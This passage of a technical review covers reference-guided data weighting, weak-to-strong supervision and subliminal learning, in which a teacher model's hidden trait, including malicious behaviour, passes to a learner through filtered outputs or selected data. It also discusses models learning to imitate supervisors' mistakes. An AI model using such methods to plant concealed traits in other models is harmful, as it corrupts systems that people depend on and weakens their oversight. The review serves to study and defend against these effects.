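The choice between the two sources of direction depends mostly on what a developer has:

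| | Trusted examples | Trusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A few correct examples of the target task | A trained model with matching layers and unit order |
| Obtaining the direction | Gradients at one or more checkpoints | One subtraction at each step |
| Learner of another size | Works, since the scoring model can be a different one | Needs a way to transfer the direction |
| What the direction covers | The tasks in the trusted set | Whatever the reference learned |

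The trusted sets can be very small. In LESSER's supervised fine-tuning experiments, they had 8 to 81 examples. Xia and colleagues found that training directly on such a set made the model much worse, so a set that is too small to train on can still be useful for choosing data. But a developer who wants a generally capable model, as in CLIP training, would need trusted examples of everything it should do, whereas a reference model's weights already combine the effects of millions of examples.

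A developer can also turn trusted examples into trusted weights. *Let the Target Select for Itself* describes a method called TACS, which trains the original model briefly on the trusted examples and saves an early checkpoint and a final one. It then ranks each candidate by how much its loss fell between the two checkpoints, as a fraction of the earlier loss. A candidate's loss falls when its gradients agree with the trusted gradients during this training, so this score estimates much the same quantity as LESS but needs only forward passes. TACS performed about as well as LESS in instruction tuning and used 69% less GPU time.

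The final checkpoint in TACS is trained from the same starting weights as the learner, so its units are in the same order as the learner's. That would make it a suitable reference for Grad-Mimic in fine-tuning, as long as the brief training didn't overfit the trusted examples.

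## Weaker reference models and weak-to-strong supervision

A reference trained briefly on a few trusted examples would be much weaker than most of the references described so far. Huang and colleagues tested how much this weakness matters by making Grad-Mimic's reference worse.

In the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tests, half of the learner's labels were wrong. The usual reference trained on the entire training set, apparently with correct labels, while the weaker one trained only on a clean held-out part. In the small CLIP run, the weaker reference trained on 3.5 million pairs instead of 1.3 billion.

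| Reference | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CLIP, average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.14% | 74.38% | 0.131 |
| Weaker | 93.38% | 75.81% | 0.140 |
| Usual | 93.92% | 76.82% | 0.146 |

The weaker references kept 59% to 70% of the gain. On CLIP, results with the two references differ by only 0.006, with one run each. That is less than the variation across temperatures with the usual reference, where results ranged from 0.133 to 0.146, so the CLIP test can't establish that the better reference was more useful.

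Huang and colleagues don't report the weaker CLIP reference's score, so it is also unclear how weak it was. A model they trained on the 3 million pairs with the highest CLIP scores averaged 0.165, well above both Grad-Mimic learners, so a reference trained on 3.5 million well-filtered pairs was probably still better than the learner it guided. The result would also look much the same if the reference had little effect, which remains possible when two CLIP models start from different weights.

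### Random and systematic errors

In the image tests, Huang and colleagues added random noise to the reference model's weights. This made Grad-Mimic less effective, but the learner still outperformed a model trained the ordinary way and, in some cases, the degraded reference.

Random noise does fairly little harm to a reference, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given gradient. For CIFAR-100, the last layer has 768 × 100 = 76,800 weights, so a gradient's projection onto a random direction is typically 1/277 of its length. If noise dominates the target direction, the mimic scores shrink toward zero, the shares become nearly equal, and Grad-Mimic turns into ordinary training. An equally large error in one consistent direction could do more harm.

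Two recent results on a different kind of guidance are consistent with this. *SOTAlign* (2026) uses a simple linear teacher to connect a vision model with a language model. Its results stayed well above the baseline even when random error was introduced by shuffling half of the teacher's training pairs. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) shows the effect of an unsuitable teacher. Training a robot-control model to imitate the internal features of VGGT, a vision model, lowered its 58.13% success rate under randomised conditions by 0.88 to 17.50 percentage points. The loosest of the four imitation methods lowered it the least.

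### When a weak reference hurts

In *FTFT*, Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023) found that a reference model can be somewhat weaker than the learner but not much weaker. They fine-tuned a reference model on the whole training set and, after each pass, recorded the probability it gave to each example's correct label. They then trained the learner only on the third of the examples where this probability varied most.

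The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The learner was DeBERTaV3-Large, a language model. Besides an ordinary test, Du and colleagues used an adversarial one, whose questions people had written to fool such models. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Reference | Reference, ordinary test | Learner, ordinary test | Learner, adversarial test |
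|---|---|---|---|
| None (all data) | – | 91.15 | 59.90 |
| DeBERTaV3-Large | 91.15 | 90.92 | 59.02 |
| DeBERTaV3-Small | 87.76 | 90.77 | 60.10 |
| BERT-Large | 86.25 | 89.37 | 62.00 |
| ELECTRA-Small | 82.08 | 90.84 | 50.68 |
| TinyBERT | 67.29 | 89.26 | 42.47 |

BERT-Large gave the best adversarial result even though it is clearly weaker than the learner. Its lead of 2.1 points over ordinary training is about the size of the variation between runs, but it also led by 3.5 and 2.7 points on two other adversarial tests. The losses of 9 and 17 points with the two weakest references are far too large to be noise.

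Du and colleagues attribute the losses to what each reference model learns. A capable reference model learns the easy examples almost immediately, so its probabilities change most on difficult ones. A very weak one takes the whole training run to learn the easy examples and never learns the difficult ones, so its probabilities change most on the easy examples and the rule selects those.

Training on easy examples is enough to do well on the ordinary test. With ELECTRA-Small as the reference, the learner lost only 0.3 points on it, so a developer who ran no other test would miss the damage.

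Huang and colleagues recommend checking the reference on a small trusted benchmark before using it. The FTFT results support this, since the two harmful references were also the least accurate. But the accuracy cut-off, somewhere between 82% and 86%, could be identified only afterwards, and it won't be the same for other tasks or methods. RHO-LOSS, for example, worked with a reference that scored 62%.

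BERT-Large answered only 20% of the adversarial questions correctly, which is worse than guessing, yet the learner it guided reached 62%. The learner could do better because BERT-Large only influenced which correctly labelled examples it saw and didn't supply any answers.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

In weak-to-strong supervision, the weaker model does supply the answers that the stronger model trains on. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it as a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising models far more capable than themselves. Developers currently train AI assistants partly on human judgements of their work, but if such a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to tell whether the code is safe or does what they asked.

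Burns and colleagues replaced the human judges with a small language model. They fine-tuned it on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger pretrained model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct labels and called its performance the "strong ceiling".

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the learner recovers, which EleutherAI, a research group, writes as

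$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{learner} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

For example, suppose a supervisor with 70% accuracy labels the data, the learner reaches 75%, and the ceiling is 80%. The learner has recovered (75 − 70)/(80 − 70), or half, of the gap. A learner that copied the supervisor exactly, including its errors, would recover none of it.

The learner in this example could have been only 60% accurate before training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses such a case to argue that the two models have complementary knowledge. The supervisor has learned the task from correct labels, and the learner has knowledge from pretraining that the supervisor lacks.

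When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when they added a loss term that rewards confident predictions, which helps GPT-4 keep its own answer when that answer differs from the label. Recovery was poor when the task was to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer, and no method worked consistently in all settings.

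### Surpassing a reference without overcoming its errors

Suppose the weaker model mistakes every husky for a wolf. In weak-to-strong supervision, that model labels the learner's training data, so every husky is labelled "wolf" and the learner can recognise huskies only by going against its labels. If the same model is used only to weight the data, the husky photographs keep their correct labels. They may get low weights, but any weight above zero still pushes the learner toward the right answer.

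A guided learner can therefore surpass its reference just by learning from the labels, as DRRho-CLIP did. This doesn't show that it overcame the reference's mistakes, because it may never have trained on them. The gap-recovered measure would be misleading here, since it would attribute all the improvement from the labels to the reference. A fairer version would use ordinary training as the baseline instead of the supervisor, and a learner trained on clean labels as the ceiling.

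Huang and colleagues argue that Grad-Mimic is "not merely performing distillation", because the learner sometimes beat the degraded reference in their noise experiment. The conclusion is correct, since the reference's outputs are never training targets, but beating the reference is poor evidence for it. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, learners also beat their supervisors, even though they trained only on the supervisors' labels, which is a form of distillation. A model trained in the ordinary way would also beat a sufficiently corrupted reference.

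Huang and colleagues add that the reference's position in weight space defines "a generally beneficial optimization direction". Testing this would require the controls with a shuffled or random reference. It would also help to compare how often the guided learner and an ordinary learner repeat the reference's wrong answers on test images. A learner distilled from the same reference would show how much copying to expect. Huang and colleagues report no such comparison of mistakes, and accuracy alone can't reveal other traits the learner may have picked up from the reference.

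### How a learner outgrows weak labels

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proved that the data can give a learner trained only on a weaker model's labels an advantage over that model, even if the learner starts from random weights.

Their artificial images contain easy and hard signals. In a photograph of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. The supervisor is a linear network that can't learn the hard signals. It labels an image correctly if the image contains an easy signal, and guesses otherwise. The learner is a nonlinear network that can learn both kinds. When an image shows both a face and a tail, the supervisor labels it correctly because of the face, and the learner can also learn the tail from that example. It can then recognise dogs from the tail alone, where the supervisor only guesses.

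This requires enough images of the mixed kind. When data are scarce, the learner succeeds once

$$\frac{n\,p^2 s^4}{\sigma^4 d}$$

is above a certain constant. Here $n$ is the number of labelled images, $p$ the share with both kinds of signal, $s$ the strength of the hard signal, $\sigma$ the noise level and $d$ the number of values in each part of an image. If $p$ halves, the learner needs four times as many images.

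In a simulation, the supervisor was 85.1% accurate. With 75 images, the expression is about 0.5, and the learner memorised the labels and stayed near the supervisor's level. With 2,000 images, the expression is 13.5, and the learner did better than the supervisor. With 20,000 images, the learner became almost perfect early in training, then lost its advantage as it fit the wrong labels.

The gain was small on modified images of handwritten digits. The best learner averaged 88.5%, compared with 86.4% for its supervisor, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points over five runs.

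### The role of pretraining

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude instead, in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that the learner needs pretraining. In their mathematical model, each input is a random vector with $d$ coordinates, and the inputs vary most along one direction. The correct label depends only on the input's position along a true direction $w_*$, and the supervisor uses a rough approximation of $w_*$. Pretraining finds the direction of greatest variation from unlabelled inputs, and the learner starts from that direction.

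A random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to $w_*$. With 10,000 coordinates, the angle between them is typically within about half a degree of 90 degrees. A learner that starts from one makes almost no progress if the number of examples grows only in proportion to $d$, even when the labels are correct.

Pretraining can instead place the learner inside a region around $w_*$ where the gradient of the average loss on weak labels, $L$, satisfies

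$$\langle \nabla L(w),\, w - w_*\rangle \ \ge\ \mu\,\lVert w-w_*\rVert^2 - \phi\,\lVert w-w_*\rVert$$

The first term is the pull toward $w_*$ that correct labels would exert, with strength $\mu$. The second allows for the weak labels, which can distort the gradient by up to $\phi$. From this, Yao and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance to $w_*$ after $T$ steps is at most about

$$r\,D_0 + (1-r)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right), \qquad r = \left(1 - \frac{\delta\mu}{d}\right)^{T}$$

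$D_0$ is the squared distance from $w_*$ to the edge of the region, $\delta$ sets the step size, and $G$ limits the size of the gradients. As training continues, $r$ falls and the bound moves from $D_0$ toward a floor. This floor is higher when the weak labels distort the gradient more.

The bound alone doesn't prove that training on weak labels brings the learner closer to $w_*$ than its supervisor. The supervisor's own direction fits the weak labels perfectly, so the gradient there is zero. If the supervisor is inside the region, the inequality then implies that its squared distance from $w_*$ is at most $\phi^2/\mu^2$. This is below the floor, so the learner could satisfy the bound and still finish further from $w_*$ than the supervisor.

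If the supervisor is outside the region, the learner finishes closer to $w_*$ than the supervisor, but it also started closer, because pretraining had already put it inside. The weak labels are still essential for choosing which of the two directions along the line of greatest variation the learner should take. This matches the hope of Burns and colleagues that weak labels can draw out what a strong model already knows.

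The proof guarantees only a tiny region, with a radius between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees in three worked cases. In simulations, the region extended to about 50 degrees.

Yao and colleagues also tested 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B on predicting which responses are more helpful or less harmful, using labels from models with about a billion parameters. Learners built on Pythia checkpoints were more accurate than their supervisor only after roughly the first 15 checkpoints, and their accuracy eventually levelled off.

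This result was close to inevitable, because an early checkpoint is a poor model whatever its size. Yao and colleagues also froze each checkpoint and trained only a new last layer, so the learner could not acquire new features from the labels. The test confirms that the learner needs some source of features, but it can't show whether full fine-tuning could have supplied them.

The two theories disagree mainly because they assume different tasks. Oh and colleagues consider hard signals that a model can learn from a random start, while Yao and colleagues consider labels with no simple trend that an untrained learner could follow. They accept that pretraining is unnecessary in some theoretical settings, but claim that language models need it in practice.

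### What carries over to weighting

Weight-based guidance differs most from weak labels in the distortion $\phi$. Suppose every label is correct and the learner can fit them all. Then at $w_*$ each example's loss is at its minimum, so each sample gradient is zero, and so is every weighted average of them. A poor reference may therefore slow the learner down, but it can't change where training should end.

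This protection weakens when some labels are wrong, which is the case Grad-Mimic is meant for, or when the learner is too small to fit all the examples at once. The examples then push the learner toward different answers, and the shares determine which examples it fits.

A fine-tuned learner already has a good starting point, but a CLIP model trained from scratch does not. The proof that learning fails from a random start assumes ordinary updates, so it is an open question whether updates weighted toward a good reference could make up for missing pretraining.

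The mechanism described by Oh and colleagues could work well with weighting. Suppose the reference has learned only the easy signals and the learner has not learned anything yet. On a mixed image, which contains both easy and hard signals, the learner's loss is 0.69 and the reference's might be 0.05, so the excess loss is 0.64. On an image with only hard signals, both models perform at chance and the excess loss is 0. Weighting by excess loss therefore favours the mixed images, from which the learner can learn the hard signals. If all the labels are correct, the learner also has no label errors to fit later in the run.

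### When nobody has trusted labels

Reference-guided weighting depends on good labels or a good reference model. For a new subject without a suitable reference, Huang and colleagues suggest first training one on a small held-out dataset, and their own examples used clean labels. Their check on a trusted benchmark also needs correct answers. Clean labels and correct answers aren't available for tasks that people can't evaluate.

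Suppose a developer has only a weak model and uses it both to label the data and as the reference for excess loss. On one example, the weak model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wrong answer, and the stronger learner assigns that answer 0.1. The learner's loss on the weak label is 2.30 and the reference's is 0.11, so the excess loss is about 2.2. On another example, both models assign 0.9 to the right answer, and the excess loss is 0. Selecting data by excess loss would therefore concentrate training on the weak model's mistakes, while the confidence term of Burns and colleagues is meant to do the opposite.

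A second reference with different errors could avoid this. But if it were good enough to recognise the supervisor's mistakes, the developer could often use it to label the data instead.

Using the supervisor's own confidence seems safer. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters learned from 30% of a set of human preference labels, and the remaining data was used to train models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models' average score was 53.9 with human labels, 55.8 with plain weak labels, and 56.6 with the confidence-based method. Another language model did the scoring, so the higher scores don't mean that people would prefer the answers. The weak model also still needed human labels for its own training.

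Without correct answers, a developer can't compute the gap recovered, since both the ceiling and the test scores depend on those answers. It is also hard to choose when to stop training, because a learner can lose its advantage by fitting the weak labels for too long. Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct labels many times while developing their methods, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

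They also give two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their experiments. GPT-4's pretraining text included many examples of people doing similar tasks well, whereas a future model may have no examples of superhuman work. Future models will also probably be very good at predicting human judgements, including mistakes, which would make it easier for them to learn to imitate their supervisors instead of giving the right answer.

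## What a learner takes over from its reference model

The mimic score rates each example by whether it moves the learner toward the reference, so an error in the reference's position becomes an error in the scores. In the three-example batch used to introduce the score, the learner was at (0, 0) and the reference at (3, 4). Suppose (3, 4) is where the learner should end up, but the reference is at (3, −4). The shares are for a temperature of 0.5:

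| Example | Negative gradient | Score with reference (3, 4) | Share | Score with reference (3, −4) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.68 | −0.28 | 0.10 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| C | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.0 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

C now outranks A, even though C points directly away from the optimum and A points straight at it. With a learning rate of 1, the learner moves to (0.46, −0.17), which is 4.88 from the optimum. It would have ended up 4.81 away with ordinary training and 4.15 away with the right reference. The convergence theorem guarantees no net gain here, because its penalty for the reference's distance from the optimum far exceeds the gain.

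One such step does little damage, but the reference stays fixed, so the same error affects every later step, even if the rest of the reference is accurate. B's score doesn't change, because the two references match on the first weight.

### Which data a biased filter removes

Nobody appears to have measured which groups of people the mimic score favours, but there is good evidence about the CLIP score, which also uses a trained model to rank image-caption pairs. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) used the CLIP score to select the top 30% of DataComp's small pool of 12.8 million pairs, then compared how often pairs from different groups passed. The pool has no demographic information, so they inferred it from words in the captions, a commercial face-analysis program and web addresses.

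English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed the CLIP filter. The overall pass rate was 30%, which implies that about 20% of the other captions passed and that English captions made up about 57% of the filtered data. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. Websites with non-Western country domains also had lower pass rates. That gap was smaller among English captions, so language explains part of it.

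Among 11,000 images with a single face, the program classified 42.1% more faces as male than as female. After filtering, the difference was 63.9%, so the male share rose from about 59% to 62%. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification" because the group with fewer images also lost a larger fraction of them. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words.

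The pattern doesn't hold for every group. When Hong and colleagues grouped faces by race, images of white people made up two thirds of the total but passed less often than images of Black or Latino people. Images of Asian people passed least often.

The inferred groups contain errors, and a low pass rate may reflect worse captions on the websites where a group's pictures appear. Hong and colleagues also didn't train models on the filtered data, so worse performance for the excluded groups is a prediction. But CLIP does have biases of its own. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, a 2025 audit of another CLIP-filtered dataset, cites a test in which gender-neutral image searches with CLIP returned men in about 64% of results.

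These biases could reach Grad-Mimic indirectly. The reference model in its CLIP tests was trained on pairs that Gadre and colleagues selected partly by CLIP score, so a bias in OpenAI's model could have shaped the reference's training data, then its weights, and finally the mimic scores. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns of a similar loop when a model filters its own training data, because the model tends to keep examples that confirm what it has already learned. The paper's method counters this with a data-mixing strategy.

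### Subliminal learning

A learner can acquire a trait from data that show no sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to the trait. Another copy of the same model, fine-tuned on the numbers, also came to prefer owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes computer code or step-by-step reasoning.

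This is a form of distillation. Part of the explanation is a short calculation about a learner and a teacher that started from the same weights.

Let $\Delta$ be the teacher's weight change since the shared start. The learner, still at the start, trains to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, with half the squared error as the loss. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the rate at which each of those outputs changes with each weight. For a small $\Delta$, the teacher's outputs differ from the learner's by about $J\Delta$. The learner's gradient is then $-J^{\top}J\Delta$, and its first step $\delta$ satisfies

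$$\delta \approx \eta\, J^{\top}J\,\Delta, \qquad \langle \delta, \Delta\rangle \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ \ge\ 0$$

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the step in this form. To this approximation, the inner product can't be negative, whatever the inputs, and it is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect the outputs that the learner copies.

Suppose the teacher acquired a trait through one small gradient step on some "trait loss". Then the teacher's update $\Delta$ points against the gradient of that loss, so a learner's step that has a positive inner product with $\Delta$ also lowers the trait loss.

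In the two-weight example, suppose both models start at (1, 1), and training on the input (1, 0) has taken the teacher to (2, 1). The learner copies the teacher only on the input (1, 2), where the teacher outputs 4 and the learner 3. One step of gradient descent on the ordinary squared error, with a learning rate of 0.05, moves the learner to (1.1, 1.2). Its output on (1, 0), which it never trained on, rises from 1 to 1.1, toward the teacher's 2.

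The guarantee covers only the direction in weight space and the loss that produced the teacher's change, not every behaviour. On the input (1, −1), for example, the learner's output falls from 0 to −0.1, while the teacher's is 1. If the learner had copied the teacher only on (0, 1), where both models already output 1, its weights would not have changed.

### Small effects over many steps

The calculation covers only the first step. After that, the learner's Jacobian changes, and later steps could lead away from the teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether they do, using small networks for handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The learner, which had the same starting weights as the teacher, then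 learned to copy only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

Over 100 runs, the learner averaged 55% accuracy on real digits, with a range of 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%. The gradient for copying the extra outputs had a positive cosine similarity with the gradient for classifying digits on 78% of steps, but the average similarity was only 0.0075, so the two were nearly perpendicular on average.

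That slight agreement was enough to produce the whole effect. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that would also have helped with digits, the learner's accuracy on digits fell to 10%, though it copied the extra outputs just as well as before.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same accumulation in language models. They scored each number sequence by how much more likely the model was to produce it when instructed to have the trait. The score correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the effect of training on one example for one step. They then sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a separate learner on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average score and its learner's movement toward the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging over a group reduces noise, which would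 raise the correlation by itself, so the increase can't all be attributed to accumulation.

How much passes also depends on which outputs the learner copies. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher on digits and clothing, with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The learner copied only the teacher's digit outputs, on pictures of digits. In a network with four hidden units, the learner confused trousers and sandals 41% as often as the teacher did. Wider networks passed on less, and two small convolutional networks almost nothing. (A simulated quantum circuit, the paper's main subject, passed on 95%.)

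### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which fits the calculation. To explain this, Blank and colleagues proposed in June 2026 that the learner acquires a "steering vector", a direction in its internal activations that shifts its behaviour toward the trait. Different models represent the same trait with different directions, so numbers from one model carry little information for another.

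Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed in October that a shared start isn't necessary. They fine-tuned small language models to prefer an animal, trained other models on the numbers these teachers wrote, and varied what the two models had in common. They compared each learner with a control trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The last column of the table covers only the runs in which the learner's probability of naming the animal was higher than in every control run:

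| Teacher and learner | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |
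| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more runs beat all the controls than chance would explain. But the table's medians leave out the less successful runs, so they overstate the typical rise between different models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often required training so long that it damaged the learner's general language ability.

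Some of the signal was in how often the teacher wrote each number, rather than in hidden patterns in the sequences. When Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random with the same frequencies, Pythia learners still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo learners acquired 5% to 36%.

Tang and colleagues also tested distillation in which learners matched the teacher's probabilities for each next token on ordinary text. A preference for bears passed from teacher to learner in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The text contained no animals, but the teacher's probabilities included the word "bear". Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it between two sizes of Pythia. Filtering the text is therefore not enough to prevent transfer if the learner is trained on the teacher's probabilities.

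Learners acquired almost nothing early in pretraining, even from strongly biased teachers. If weighting behaves similarly, a CLIP model trained from scratch may take over little from its reference at first.

### Passing on a trait by choosing data

In all these experiments, the teacher supplied the training targets. Reference-guided weighting does not change the targets, so *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) is the closer comparison. It passed on traits only by choosing which existing examples a learner trained on.

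In one study, researchers started with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. They scored the pairs using a model instructed to show a particular trait, and kept the highest-scoring part of the dataset. Most examples are not about the trait, but each has a slight positive or negative correlation with it, and the effects of many slight positive correlations add up. Models trained on the chosen subsets acquired particular preferences, took on a different persona, or replied in a language that never appeared in the data. The same subset worked on models with different architectures.

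*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that such a subset strengthens the trait more than a random subset of the same dataset. Lecture notes from MIT interpret these effects as amplifying tendencies the model already had, which would explain why choosing data can be enough to strengthen a trait.

The scores are closely related to the excess loss. Aden-Ali and colleagues compare each response's log-probability with and without the instruction. The difference is an excess loss in which the model with the instruction is the reference and the same model without it is the learner. A developer who selected data by excess loss, using a reference that happened to have a trait, would therefore be doing something similar by accident.

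The effect should be weaker when it is accidental, because an instruction isolates one trait, whereas an ordinary reference model differs from the learner in everything it has learned. Aden-Ali and colleagues also expect selection to be less effective on ordinary fine-tuning data than on preference pairs, because such data are often less varied.

### How far this applies to weighting real data

Nobody appears to have tested whether Grad-Mimic passes on an unrelated trait. The update rules suggest that it could, though this is an inference. At a high temperature, the softmax gives example $i$ a share of about $\frac{1}{b}\big(1 + (m_{i,t} - \bar m)/\tau\big)$, where $\bar m$ is the batch's average score. Substituting this into the update shows that re-weighting adds approximately

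$$\frac{\eta}{\tau}\,\Sigma\,\frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert}$$

to the ordinary step. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the batch's gradients, which describes the directions in which they vary. At the shared start, distillation takes the step $\eta J^{\top}J\,v_t$, because $\Delta$ is then the target direction. Both expressions multiply the target direction by a matrix that can't reverse it, so neither can have a negative inner product with it. In this sense, weighting has its own version of the one-step result.

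The matrix $J^{\top}J$ depends on the outputs that the learner copies, while $\Sigma$ depends on the variation among real examples. If every example in the batch favours the trait equally, weighting the examples cannot select for it. A preference for owls could hardly pass through labelled photographs of flowers, but a large collection of web text contains many more slight correlations that could carry it.

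A learner takes over the reference's errors about the task itself more easily when labels are noisy. In the two-weight example, suppose the correct output for the input (1, 2) is 3, but half of its copies in the dataset are labeled 4 and half are labeled 2. The learner, with weights (1, 1), correctly outputs 3, while the reference, with weights (2, 1), wrongly outputs 4. The mimic score is 2 for the label 4 and −2 for the label 2.

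At a temperature of 4, in a batch with one copy of each example, the label 4 has a share of 0.73 and the label 2 has a share of 0.27, so the weighted average of the labels is 3.46. Training raises the learner's output, and the weighted average falls as the learner approaches the reference, until the two meet at about 3.3. The learner has then taken on about a third of the reference's error, even though every label came from the data. A filter that kept only examples with positive scores would leave only the 4s, and the learner would take on the whole error. Selection by excess loss would also favour the 4s. If all the labels were 3, the learner would have no gradient and would not move.

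Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, consider a model that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They prove that this makes a bad trait more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to. By the same reasoning, a developer who weights data should check whether examples with an unwanted property tend to get high scores.

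Africa and Mani's experiments also suggest that choosing examples is often the smaller influence. They trained models with deliberately induced faults on labels that the models had produced themselves. Much of the reduction in some faults occurred even without selecting among the outputs. (They left out subliminal learning because they couldn't induce it reliably.)

A direct test of Grad-Mimic would need two reference models fine-tuned from the same weights on the same task, only one of which has an unrelated trait. A developer would use each reference to weight the same real data for a separate new learner, then compare the two learners on the trait. Tang and colleagues used a similar control when they compared biased teachers with "placebo" teachers trained on documents that didn't mention animals.

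### Checking the reference on a trusted benchmark

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a biased reference could lead to low-quality data. They argue that testing the reference on a small, trusted benchmark is much easier than building the validation sets other methods need.

Such a test would catch a reference that is bad at the task overall, but it can reveal only errors that affect the benchmark's examples. If the references at (3, 4) and (3, −4) belong to the two-weight model, they output 4 and −4 on the input (0, 1), so a benchmark that includes this input would reveal the bad one. Both output 3 on the input (1, 0), so a benchmark with only that input would not distinguish them.

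An average score can hide a reference model's failures even when the benchmark tests for them. Suppose ten of a benchmark's 1,000 images come from a rare group, and a reference with 90% accuracy on the rest gets all ten wrong. Its overall score falls by less than 1 point, about the same as the sampling error. A separate score for the group would reveal the failure. A smaller weakness would be much harder to detect, since a drop from 90% to 80% within the group is only one more mistake. Separate scores also require someone to have thought of the group and labelled it.

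A benchmark may also share the reference model's bias. Hong and colleagues point out that developers chose CLIP-score thresholds to maximise results on particular tests, such as ImageNet accuracy. A filter can do well on those tests while discarding captions in languages the tests don't cover. Hong and colleagues also cite work by Fang and colleagues in which a more accurate CLIP model didn't always select better training data.

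Benchmarks have a further limitation for weight-based methods, because they test only what the reference computes, not how its weights are arranged. Swapping hidden units in the reference made Grad-Mimic favour the wrong label, yet the swapped reference would pass any benchmark that the original passed.

Traits unrelated to the task are even harder to find. A developer could ask the reference about its favourite animal, but Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that the trait a learner acquires often differs slightly from the teacher's. They compared 30 traits at a time, such as 30 colours. In 678 of 900 cases, the learner's probability of naming some other trait rose by a larger factor than its probability of naming the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the learner's probability of naming "green" by a larger factor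 than its probability of naming "emerald". A test for one named trait can therefore miss most of the effect.

It makes sense to check the selected data and the learner as well. Grad-Mimic computes a share for every example, so a developer with group labels could compare average shares between groups with almost no extra computation. Comparing the learner with a second one trained with equal shares would show which errors and preferences came from the weighting. When nobody knows which trait to look for, SALVE, a method from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, may help. It searches for a prompt that expresses the trait hidden in a dataset, and it recovered such prompts from subsets chosen by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method.

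If the trait is known, a developer can also restrain it during training. Liu and colleagues measured how far a learner had moved in the direction of a trait and penalised movement outside a narrow range. In a test with a malicious teacher, this cut the share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment used a more general restraint, which kept the learner's outputs close to their starting values early in training and then gradually relaxed. It was less effective, and digit accuracy, the trait it was meant to block, fell only from 55% to 49%.
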